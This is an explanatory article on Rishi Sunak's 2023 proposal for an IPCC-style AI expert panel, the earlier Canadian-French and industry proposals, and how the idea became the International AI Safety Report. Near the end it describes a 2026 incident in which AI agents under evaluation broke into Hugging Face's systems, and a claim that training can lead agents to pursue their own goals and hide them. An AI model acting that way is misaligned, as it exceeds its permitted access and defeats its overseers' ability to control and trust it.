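# Rishi Sunak's October 2023 proposal for a global expert panel on AI risks

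## What Sunak proposed on 26 October 2023

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, proposed an international panel of experts that would publish a report on the state of AI science. He announced the idea in a speech at the Royal Society in London, six days before the UK opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and said the UN's climate science panel inspired it. The proposal led to what is now the International AI Safety Report, though its organisation differs a good deal from what Sunak described.

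The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these included the model behind ChatGPT, but not software built for a single job, such as reading eye scans. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said it was urgent because companies were about to release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as the best existing one, and neither they nor governments could tell beforehand what those models would be able to do.

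### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science. Its members are 195 governments. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, and thousands more review the drafts. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors assess published literature and do no research of their own. They may set out risks and the implications of different responses, but they do not tell governments what to do.

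Governments take part again at the end, when national delegates go through each major report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on the text. During the session, they consult the scientists who drafted the summary so that no change contradicts the report's chapters. In a second fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) calls this process "approval" and distinguishes it from "acceptance", a lighter procedure in which governments agree that the full report's chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating the wording.

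The usual argument for letting diplomats edit a scientific summary is that it gives governments ownership of the result. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss that sentence later. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, arguing in 2009 that all governments had approved the report and so had "full ownership of its contents".

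The drawback is that governments also control the timetable and the money. In October 2026 they failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree when to publish the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them after a 2028 UN review of climate action, while other countries wanted all of them ready in time for it. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reported that the impasse had by then lasted nearly three years. In December the governments agreed on the 2027 budget but postponed the decision on the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

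None of that had happened when Sunak spoke, but the IPCC already had a reputation for slowness. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on the day of the speech, mentioned that criticism and the complaint that the IPCC's findings are not binding. The think tank still thought a similar body could help governments that knew too little about AI risk.

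### The passage in the speech

Sunak proposed the panel in one sentence, after explaining why it was needed. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that countries lacked a "shared understanding" of the risks and could not hope to deal with them together without one. A joint statement at the summit would start to build that understanding, and the panel would keep it up to date as AI rapidly advanced. This reasoning calls for a series of reports, but Sunak promised "a" report and did not mention a second.

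For the panel, Sunak wanted to "take inspiration" from the IPCC, which he described as existing to reach an international scientific consensus. His description was a bit loose, since IPCC reports also point out where the literature contains several views. Some listeners thought he meant more than inspiration. Stickings, in *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, wrote that the summit would have to approve an AI equivalent of the IPCC. After the summit, Clifford told MPs that the government was "slightly careful about the analogy" because in some ways it did not fit.

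Sunak's proposal differs most from the IPCC in what "panel" means. The IPCC's Panel is made up of governments, and the scientists are authors who work for it. Sunak's panel would consist of experts chosen by governments, so it corresponds to the IPCC's authors, and nothing in the speech corresponds to the IPCC's Panel. Sunak did not say whether governments would approve the experts' text. Government approval gives IPCC summaries their diplomatic weight but also slows them down.

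Sunak said the panel would be "truly global" and "nominated by the countries and organisations attending". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because Clifford counted 28 countries at the summit, about a seventh of the IPCC's membership, so most of the world's governments could not have nominated anyone. It is also unclear which organisations Sunak meant. The guests he listed in the same speech included civil society groups and the companies building AI, so on a plain reading a company attending the summit could have nominated its own staff, though he may only have meant international organisations. Four days later, in *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* (2023), a newspaper article under his own name, he repeated the proposal in almost the same words. The panel was now to be "nominated by those attending the summit", which still left unclear whether companies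 could nominate members.

Sunak named one product for the panel, a "State of AI Science report". In the speech, he did not give the panel's size or budget, name a host or secretariat, or say how often the report would appear, who would approve its text, or whether industry would take part.

### What the earlier documents add

Some of these missing details had been reported a week earlier. On 19 October, Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) covered papers that the UK had circulated to summit guests. One of those papers described the panel in more detail than Sunak later did.

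| | IPCC | UK paper reported by Milligan and Deutsch | Sunak's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the panel | Representatives of 195 governments | Academics from different countries | Experts |
| Who chooses them | Each government | Countries at the summit | Countries and organisations at the summit |
| Product | Assessment reports, usually in four parts | "State of the science" report on AI safety | "State of AI Science report" |
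| How often | Once per cycle of several years | Every year | Open |
| New research | No | No | Open |
| Who approves the text | Governments | Not reported | Open |

The paper's panel resembles a smaller, faster IPCC without government participation. It would have summarised existing research, as the IPCC does, but every year. Its members were to be academics, which would probably have excluded company employees. Sunak committed himself to less by leaving these details out of his speech. He may have done so because they were too specific for a general audience, or because the UK was still negotiating.

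The subject also changed, from AI safety in the paper to AI science in general in the title Sunak used in the speech. He never used the word "frontier", and many of his examples were narrow systems, such as a model that diagnoses disease from a picture of the eye and a tool that prepares papers for benefits tribunals. Someone who had only heard the speech could have expected a report on every kind of AI.

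Other documents set out a narrower focus on frontier AI. The draft summit communiqué that Milligan and Deutsch saw, dated 16 October, said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of general-purpose AI, but it also included some dangerous narrow systems. The UK government's press release for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, limited the summit's main business to misuse of frontier AI, for instance to design bioweapons, and loss of control over it. The summit would give some discussion to bias, election disruption and online safety where frontier AI was involved, and leave the rest to other forums. On 2 November the UK government (2023) also limited the report itself to the "capabilities and risks of frontier AI".

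Kieran Zucker, who lectures on health data science at Leeds, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* that most of the speech's own examples were task-specific systems. Zucker added that these systems were far more common than frontier models and carried most of the same risks.

### The panel among the other announcements

Sunak spent most of the speech on subjects other than the panel. His main announcement was the AI Safety Institute, a UK government body that would test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme. He said that the UK had already put £100 million into the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, and that AI companies had given the country privileged access to their models. The panel had no money and no such access. The institute would produce new evidence, while the panel would presumably collect what others had found. Observers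 did not always distinguish between the two bodies. Chatham House, for example, suggested that the institute itself might be the forerunner of an IPCC for AI.

Sunak also defended the UK's invitation to China, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. If attending countries could nominate panel members, the invitation also offered China a part in choosing the experts. Sandle (2023), in *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, reported that on the day of the speech Sunak could not guarantee a Chinese representative would come.

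The comparison to the IPCC had also been made before. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, and Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt suggested an International Panel on AI Safety on the same model earlier in October 2023, as Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel* recounts.

### Understanding first, regulating later

The most disputed line of the speech was that the UK would not "rush to regulate". Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". His argument was roughly that legislators need to know what AI systems can do and how they fail before deciding what a law should require or forbid, and even the developers do not fully know what their models could become capable of. On this reasoning, a law written now would probably aim at the wrong thing, so governments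 should build up their knowledge first. The institute would do this in the UK and the panel would do it internationally.

The argument had serious defenders. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) thought it right to establish the facts before jumping to solutions, and thought that holding off let the government adapt as the technology changed. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, told the Science Media Centre that it would be premature to legislate against existential threats while researchers disagreed about whether they existed. The CBI (2023), the employers' federation, welcomed the line on regulation but asked the government to put equal effort into carrying out its existing AI governance plans. In *AI overregulation risks human progress*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, accepted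 safety measures for specific problems as they arose but worried more that fearmongering would damage a young industry.

Legislators never "fully" understand what they regulate, and the critics thought legislators understood AI well enough to regulate it. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute cited non-discrimination law and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already had rules for automated data processing. Such laws set out what society expects of a decision, whatever technology produces it. A bank that is barred from refusing loans on grounds of race is still barred when it uses a neural network, and a judge can apply the law without knowing how the network works. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, objected to the timing in a comment to the Science Media Centre. International rules take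 years to negotiate, so the difficulty of getting them right was a reason to start at once.

Zucker's objection is perhaps the most awkward for Sunak because it uses his own premise. In the speech, Sunak promoted AI in hospitals and public services while admitting that nobody fully understood its safety. If that lack of understanding is a reason to hold back on legislating, it also seems to be a reason to hold back on adopting AI.

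These objections apply more strongly to some parts of the argument than to others. "We don't yet understand" was a weak argument about bias, fraud and deepfakes, which researchers had studied for years. It was much stronger for future systems that might escape human control, because experts disagreed about the basic facts and legislators would have had little information to work from. Nicole Wheeler, who works on biological risks at Birmingham, granted that Sunak had asked a real question but concluded that governments could not safely wait for evidence of harm, especially from openly released models, whose use developers can no longer restrict or track. She argued that governments therefore needed rules that could change faster than ordinary policy does.

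Sunak never said that laws had to wait for the panel's report, and a panel that summarises research does not stop a parliament from legislating. But he also didn't say what finding, or what level of understanding, would be enough to act on. Before he raised the problem of understanding, he gave another reason for holding back, which no report could remove. He called the reluctance to regulate "a point of principle", because the UK would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. IPPR's *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) had warned the day before that global cooperation needed strong national supervision to support it. The speech offered testing by the new institute but no new enforcement powers.

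Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, wanted researchers working under an "IPCC equivalent for AI" to examine data on the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis, independently of the companies that run them. He thought regulation might be necessary if the companies refused to share the data. Some law would then have to come before understanding, the reverse of Sunak's order. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company, but the firms that build frontier AI hold much of the evidence about it, so a panel that reads only published work depends on what they choose to publish.

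Only two of the 22 people whose reactions the Science Media Centre collected mentioned the panel. Wheeler called it promising but not a concrete step towards regulation. Natasha McCarthy of the Royal Academy of Engineering looked forward to more detail and asked for engineers to be involved. Others objected to the summit's agenda and guest list. Gina Neff of Cambridge, who was in the audience, wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) that skills and "meaningful legislation" were not up for discussion. Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect, in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, protested that the summit excluded workers and unions. Under Sunak's nomination rule, they would also have been excluded from the choice of experts.

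## From a panel on all of AI to a panel on safety

Canada and France proposed an IPCC for AI five years before Sunak did. Their panel would have included members from civil society and covered nearly everything AI might affect, from privacy to jobs. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a panel on both the risks and the benefits of AI. In October a group that included the heads of two AI companies proposed a panel on safety alone. Sunak's proposal was closest to that one.

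### The panel Canada and France wanted

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society would work independently in the group to study the technology and the consequences of using it. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research wanted an IPCC for AI (a "GIEC de l'IA"), whose independent experts would inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions.

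By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Its mission, according to the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. The panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. The mandate's eight sample themes included privacy, trust, the future of work, law and justice, and equity, but not safety.

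IPAI would also have been closer to policy than the IPCC is. It was to do its analysis "in order to guide AI policy development", a phrase that later caused trouble.

Some of the themes raised a different problem. Chivot, in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, argued that the IPCC model suits climate science because there is an objective truth to find, but that it could not settle ethical questions or tell a country how much economic disruption to accept in return for technological progress. Researchers can estimate how many drivers would lose their jobs to self-driving lorries, but no review of the literature can determine whether cheaper freight is worth the lost jobs. This is a good objection to a panel that tries to judge such trade-offs, but a weaker one to a panel that sticks to the estimates, as the IPCC does. Chivot also complained that the panel would duplicate existing work,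 including that of a UN centre on AI and an EU expert group on ethics.

### How the panel became a partnership

In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft declaration for IPAI and planned to launch the panel at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz. Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The only other G7 country, the United States, was not on the list.

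American officials thought the plan was too restrictive. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, said it looked overly bureaucratic and could hold back US companies, as Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (2020) reported. Kay Mathiesen, a philosopher at the university, replied that the G7 could not impose regulations on American industry, so just joining a group that did research and made recommendations could not put the country behind. The G7 does lack that formal power, but a panel set up to guide policy might influence the laws of other countries where American companies sell their products. Mathiesen later argued for joining on similar grounds, saying that US firms might have to follow the other G7 members' rules whether or not the United States took part.

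The US joined in May 2020, after about a year of negotiations and some changes to the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the Americans had worked hard to make clear that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body" (*US Joins International AI Panel*, Manufacturing Business Technology). He also wanted a counterweight to China, whose companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

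By then the panel had a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the name changed as a result of US membership, because the Trump administration did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change. But Northeastern University was already using the new name in January 2020, while the US was still refusing to join. If the administration's objection did lead to the change, the new name was probably a concession to persuade the US to join.

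The partnership's purpose changed along with its name. Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. Four working groups would cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders did not repeat the 2018 promise of reports and assessments, the part of IPAI that most resembled the IPCC.

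Participants never agreed on what GPAI was for. According to Brookings, experts joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The US and some large European governments insisted that bodies with a formal mandate should make policy, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little useful work.

The way GPAI was funded and run made this worse. Canada and France ran the substantive work through centres in Montreal and Paris, so other members felt they had little say. Those members also found it nearly impossible to fund the working groups, because governments can rarely give money to another government's centre. Staff also changed often. GPAI grew from 15 members to 29, but in July 2024 it announced that it would merge with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and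 Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that already hosted its secretariat.

### Risks and benefits, with companies at the table

Von der Leyen took up the IPCC comparison twice in September 2023. On 10 September, at the G20 summit in New Delhi, she called for a similar body for AI, with extra outreach to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators, who would provide knowledge of both the risks and the "potential benefits for humanity". She added that the effort would eventually have to reach the wider UN membership (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*).

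Three days later, in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament, von der Leyen (2023) repeated the call. She wanted "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table", but did not mention a report or say how the members would be chosen. The panel would help governments respond quickly and together, building on the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI.

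Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the same warning by AI experts about the risk of extinction, but they drew different conclusions about the law. Von der Leyen's panel was one part of a framework whose first part was regulation, and she urged the Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible. She evidently did not think legislators had to wait until they understood AI better. Her panel would have kept them informed while the rules were in force.

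### Safety and nothing else

On 19 October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Suleyman (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, listed the questions it would answer: which models exist, what they can do, what their risks are, where they might be in three years, and who is deploying them. Computer scientists and other researchers would run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. It would not do primary research or propose policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

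A longer list of principles followed on 27 October, the day after Sunak's speech, with five more signatories, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted the panel to concentrate on safety and security, which they called the most urgent problem in AI governance, and to leave other issues to "different fora". The panel would have no regulatory or policymaking authority. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. It would also go beyond summarising published research by helping to create measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed.

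### What each panel would have covered

Three subjects show how far the proposals differed: jobs lost to AI, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and AI's benefits for medicine. None of the proposals included a full list of topics, so some of the answers below are inferences.

| | IPAI, 2018 | Von der Leyen, September 2023 | IPAIS, October 2023 | Sunak, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
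| Scope | AI and its effects in general | Risks and benefits | Safety and security | Risks, with the kinds of AI left open |
| Members | Experts from government, science, industry and civil society | Scientists, companies and independent experts | Computer scientists and other researchers | Experts nominated by those at the summit |
| Product | Reports at members' request | Current science for policymakers | Regular assessments | One report |
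| Role in policy | Guide it | Support a coordinated response | Inform it without proposing policies | Build a shared understanding of risks |
| Job losses | Yes | Probably | Left to other bodies | Possibly |
| Biological weapons | On request | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Medical benefits | Probably | Yes | Left to other bodies | Probably not |

IPAI would have covered job losses because the future of work was one of its eight themes. Biological weapons fitted none of these themes, though a member could have asked for a report on them. IPAIS would have covered biological weapons, which its proposers did not mention but which are an obvious security risk. It would have left out job losses because employment belongs with the issues its proposers wanted to leave to others. Von der Leyen's formula of risks and benefits was broad enough to include job losses, biological weapons and better healthcare,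 which she named as one of AI's benefits.

Sunak's panel is the hardest to classify. Sunak began the speech with medical AI and also warned about biological weapons. He wanted the panel to track risks, so it would have had little reason to report on new treatments. He did not mention job losses, but Computer Weekly reported that the UK government's analysis of frontier AI, published the day before, listed labour market disruption among the risks. A panel on the risks of frontier AI could therefore have covered job losses, as long as frontier models caused them.

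### Whether Sunak revived the 2018 idea

Sunak can be said to have revived the idea of an IPCC for AI, in the sense that his proposal resembled an earlier one and came after it. Canada and France had wanted an international group of experts to write reports on AI for governments. GPAI's founders dropped the reports, and in 2023 Sunak proposed such a group again. His government must have known about the earlier attempt, since the UK had expressed interest in IPAI and then helped to found GPAI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also connect the two efforts in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They name a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks as one of the original motives for GPAI, and say that the release of ChatGPT made this goal more urgent.

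That is not evidence that Sunak took the idea from Canada and France. He mentioned neither IPAI nor GPAI when he announced the panel, and he again gave the IPCC as his inspiration in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He didn't revive the institution either, because GPAI still existed and the UK was still a member.

The resemblance to IPAIS is much closer. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that politicians needed to know what they were regulating before they rushed into "over-regulating", and should "take inspiration from" the IPCC. A week later Sunak made the same argument and also used the phrase "take inspiration from". But Bloomberg reported the UK's paper on its own panel on 19 October, the day the IPAIS article came out, so the British plan already existed by then. The two groups may have talked beforehand, or both may have picked up an idea that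 was going around, but the published documents do not show which.

### The case for a narrow scope

Speed is the most practical reason to keep a panel's scope narrow. Pouget and colleagues argue that a wider scope slows a report down and gives governments more to disagree about, and they say the IPCC takes five to seven years to produce its reports. But government approval causes part of that delay, so a broad report that scientists controlled might still come out quickly. A panel limited to safety would also have difficult work to do. It would have to persuade companies to share their data, and it would have to judge unreviewed papers, because researchers often publish important findings on advanced AI without peer review.

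The suggestion by Suleyman and Schmidt that IPAIS stay out of policy proposals would have done more than its narrow scope to prevent disagreement about its purpose. GPAI's members disagreed mostly about whether its experts should advise on policy, and even a panel devoted entirely to biological weapons could have the same disagreement.

Chivot's objection to IPAI over political conflict is much weaker against a panel that studies what models can do. Researchers can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and governments with very different values could accept the result. Choosing the question is still political, because a government can accept every finding about risk and still object that the benefits are missing. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative on the panel advising the first international report on advanced AI recorded a concern that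 the report's tone was "excessively negative".

The last argument for limiting the panel to safety is that other organisations already studied other AI subjects. GPAI had a working group on the future of work, and the OECD had long experience with AI policy, so a panel on all of AI would have repeated some of their work. This division of labour was sensible in principle, but GPAI produced little. Brookings credits the OECD with filling much of the gap, for example by defining and tracking harmful AI incidents.

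### The case against it

Critics of the summit's agenda worried most about harms AI was already causing. At a Royal Society event the day before Sunak's speech, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that makes generative models, said the focus on the frontier narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks", as Computer Weekly reported. Pouget and colleagues point out that a report limited to advanced general-purpose models leaves out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, both of which already have large effects on society.

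Researchers can still study facial recognition if the panel covers only safety, and frontier models can cause present harms too, including fraud and disinformation. Pouget and colleagues favour a separate report on advanced AI because the technology changes fast, its effects could be large and the science is difficult. In a general report, these risks might get one rushed chapter. But leaders have limited attention, and if the only report that heads of government discuss is about frontier AI, other harms will probably get less of it, even if good research on them exists elsewhere.

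The suspicion that a safety panel suits large companies has some basis, since its proposers included Suleyman and Amodei, who ran companies that built frontier models, and their principles protected corporate secrets. Such a panel would assess whether a model is dangerous but might never consider whether its maker has too much power. Gina Neff told the same Royal Society event that AI could become the basis of new monopolies, and that questions about who benefits were not "on the table at the summit".

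But a broad panel would not necessarily be more independent. Von der Leyen's had the wider scope, and she also wanted technology companies to take part. Any panel on frontier AI needs information from the companies, and one that studies their most powerful products could also embarrass them a good deal. A narrow panel can even cover market power, since the UK's analysis counted it among the risks of frontier AI. A panel's independence probably depends more on who chooses the experts and controls the text than on the list of topics.

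The objection about poorer countries is harder to answer. Many governments worry less about losing control of an advanced model than about missing out on AI's economic benefits or depending on foreign companies for the technology. Pouget and colleagues include in this group low-income countries as well as China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. If these governments see a report as someone else's list of priorities, its findings may not lead to much international action. Covering benefits and development would make the report more useful to them, but the UK and the US might then complain that it drew attention away from the risks.

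### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body can do everything governments want from a scientific assessment of AI. Their study grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Independent scientists can work faster and be franker about uncertain dangers, but they lack the political support that the IPCC gets from involving governments. A report that relies on peer-reviewed research is easier to trust, but it misses the newest information inside companies.

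They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on risks and benefits every few years, and governments would help to write it, much as they do at the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse the questions this group asks, but would not edit its answers. The UN could draw on the annual report without being tied to it, so a diplomatic dispute would not delay the academics' work.

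The study also considers a model between these two, the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which looks rather like Sunak's panel. The committee consists of scientists from 31 countries. Governments supply data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing economic benefits and safety standards. AI changes quickly and matters far more to national economies and security.

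The plan for two reports is persuasive about the trade-offs, but it relies on experts' judgement and comparisons with other bodies because nobody had yet tried it for AI. Governments would also have to pay for two organisations. Based on GPAI's troubles, Brookings estimates that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

Finding a host for the annual report would be difficult too. The candidates in the study were the new national AI safety institutes, which belonged to a small group of mostly rich countries; the International Science Council, which often raises money project by project; and the OECD, which has a strong record of producing yearly technical reports but does not include China. The OECD was also absorbing GPAI, so choosing it would have put the successors to Sunak's panel and the Canadian and French one in the same organisation.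 Pouget and colleagues thought that if governments could manage only one report, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable choice.

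## How the proposal became a report with an advisory panel

One week after Sunak proposed a panel that would publish a report, the plan changed so that the panel would instead advise the report's chair. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. According to the summit chair's statement, published by the UK government as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio would have a team of leading academics, and an Expert Advisory Panel with representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries" would advise him.

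The countries had agreed to support a report, but the UK chose the person who would run it. This differed from the IPCC, where governments elect the chair.

The statement also settled several questions Sunak had left open. Only countries and international organisations such as the EU would have representatives on the panel, so companies at the summit could not nominate their own staff. The report would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, without recommending policies or regulations. It was due before the next summit, which took place in Seoul about six months later. The panel may have become advisory because experts from some thirty countries could hardly have negotiated a whole text by then, though the statement gives no reason.

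### The rules of February 2024

The UK set out the working rules on 1 February 2024 in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, who writes it and its content, including the wording. Pouget and colleagues objected that the UK had set these rules unilaterally, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as rules the chair and the panel agreed on. Both accounts may be true if the UK drafted the rules and the panel then accepted them, but by then Bengio had been in charge for three months.

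Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers to guide them. The writers may cite papers that have not been peer reviewed, as long as the quality is high, because the field moves faster than journals can publish. They must also disclose their sources and interests, and explain where experts agree and where and why they disagree. Pouget and colleagues noted that these rules left no way to use companies' confidential data or classified information, or to hear from the public.

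The UN and the countries at the Bletchley summit could each nominate one member of the panel. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, with Bengio as chair. In a UK government press release, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented the panel as a way to bring in a "diverse range of opinions", a much smaller role than Sunak had given it.

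The UK runs the secretariat from its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The secretariat convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the edits. It also advises Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. The UK government later said that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content of the first full report. This may well be right, since Bengio could overrule the secretariat, but the report's independence from the UK depends a good deal on his willingness to do so.

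When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, Bengio decides, and members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The last important rule is that the reports stay neutral on policy. According to a session summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio suggested at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the reports add policy options and their likely consequences, without recommending any. The IPCC already does something similar. But GPAI's members argued for years over how close their experts should come to making policy, so Bengio's suggestion could easily start the same argument about these reports.

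### What changed later

The UK meant these working rules only for the first two versions of the first report, and wanted a review before any others came out. The accompanying notice, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no change to the procedures. Practice still changed, with the OECD gaining a seat on the panel by January 2025. Six months later, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* listed a further task for members, promoting the findings in their own countries.

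Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a longer review process for the second full report. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers and representatives of civil society and industry then commented on a combined draft. The industry reviewers came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, so companies that could not nominate a panel member could still comment. The writers now shared "full discretion" over the content with the chair, Bengio, who kept ultimate responsibility for it.

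The same edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The chair can overrule the panel's objections. Publicity for the report has often overstated the panel's role. The UK government's web page for the first version said that the panel had overseen the work, and a press release carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, described the 2026 edition as "backed by" the panel.

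### One disputed sentence, two procedures

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio calls the project "inspired by" the IPCC, but the two work very differently, as a hypothetical dispute shows. Suppose a draft of the next report includes this sentence: "Current training methods can lead AI agents to pursue goals of their own and hide what they are doing." Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

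The writers would have evidence from summer 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel, a separate group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, assessed the breach in September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel reached much the same conclusion as the imaginary sentence, but also described neglect of basic cybersecurity as part of the "default interpretation" of the incident. One country's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel cites this point and wants the imaginary sentence deleted, arguing that bad security at a company proves little about how agents learn.

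Under Bengio's rules, the nominee raises the objection when the panel discusses the draft, and the secretariat passes it to the writers with the other comments. Bengio might offer to add that the evidence comes from a small number of incidents and experiments. If the nominee still objects, Bengio can keep the sentence unchanged. The nominee sees a near-final version and asks for a footnote, and the report comes out on time. Ireland's nominee did roughly this in 2024 when objecting to the report's negative tone.

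At the IPCC, a sentence like this would probably appear both in a chapter and in the Summary for Policymakers. It is fairly safe in the chapter, where governments do not negotiate the wording. In the summary, the objecting government's delegate can hold up the sentence until the others offer something acceptable. The scientists can warn against a change that contradicts the chapter, but the delegates might still change "can lead" to "has in some cases led", or drop the sentence. If it stays in, every government there has agreed to it, including the one that objected.

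Bengio's procedure is much quicker than the IPCC's. The dispute takes up part of a meeting and adds a footnote, and no government can use it to delay publication. The first version of the report came out six and a half months after the summit, whereas IPCC assessments have followed a cycle of five to eight years, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025). Approval accounts for only part of that difference, because IPCC reports are also far longer and cover a larger subject.

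The tradeoff is that governments commit to very little in Bengio's report. No government has to accept a sentence in it, whether its nominee to the advisory panel objected to the sentence or liked it. In July 2025 Canada's nominee was its chief science advisor, but Brazil's was a university professor, whose silence in a meeting would not amount to the Brazilian government's consent. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

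IPCC reports also have a more definite use than the Safety Report. The IPCC has supplied scientific advice for the UN climate negotiations since the early 1990s, so a sentence that a delegate approves may come up again when governments negotiate over emissions. The Safety Report goes to AI summits, which have produced declarations and voluntary promises.

The IPCC's version of the sentence is not better in every way. Pouget and colleagues mention that the IPCC has been accused of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. A footnote leaves the stronger sentence in place and lets readers see who disagrees. But Bengio has already taken a side, which gives the nominee in the example one good reason to prefer the IPCC. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, said that the Hugging Face breach "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently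 trained". Anyone sceptical of that view would have to persuade him or accept a footnote.

### What the reports found

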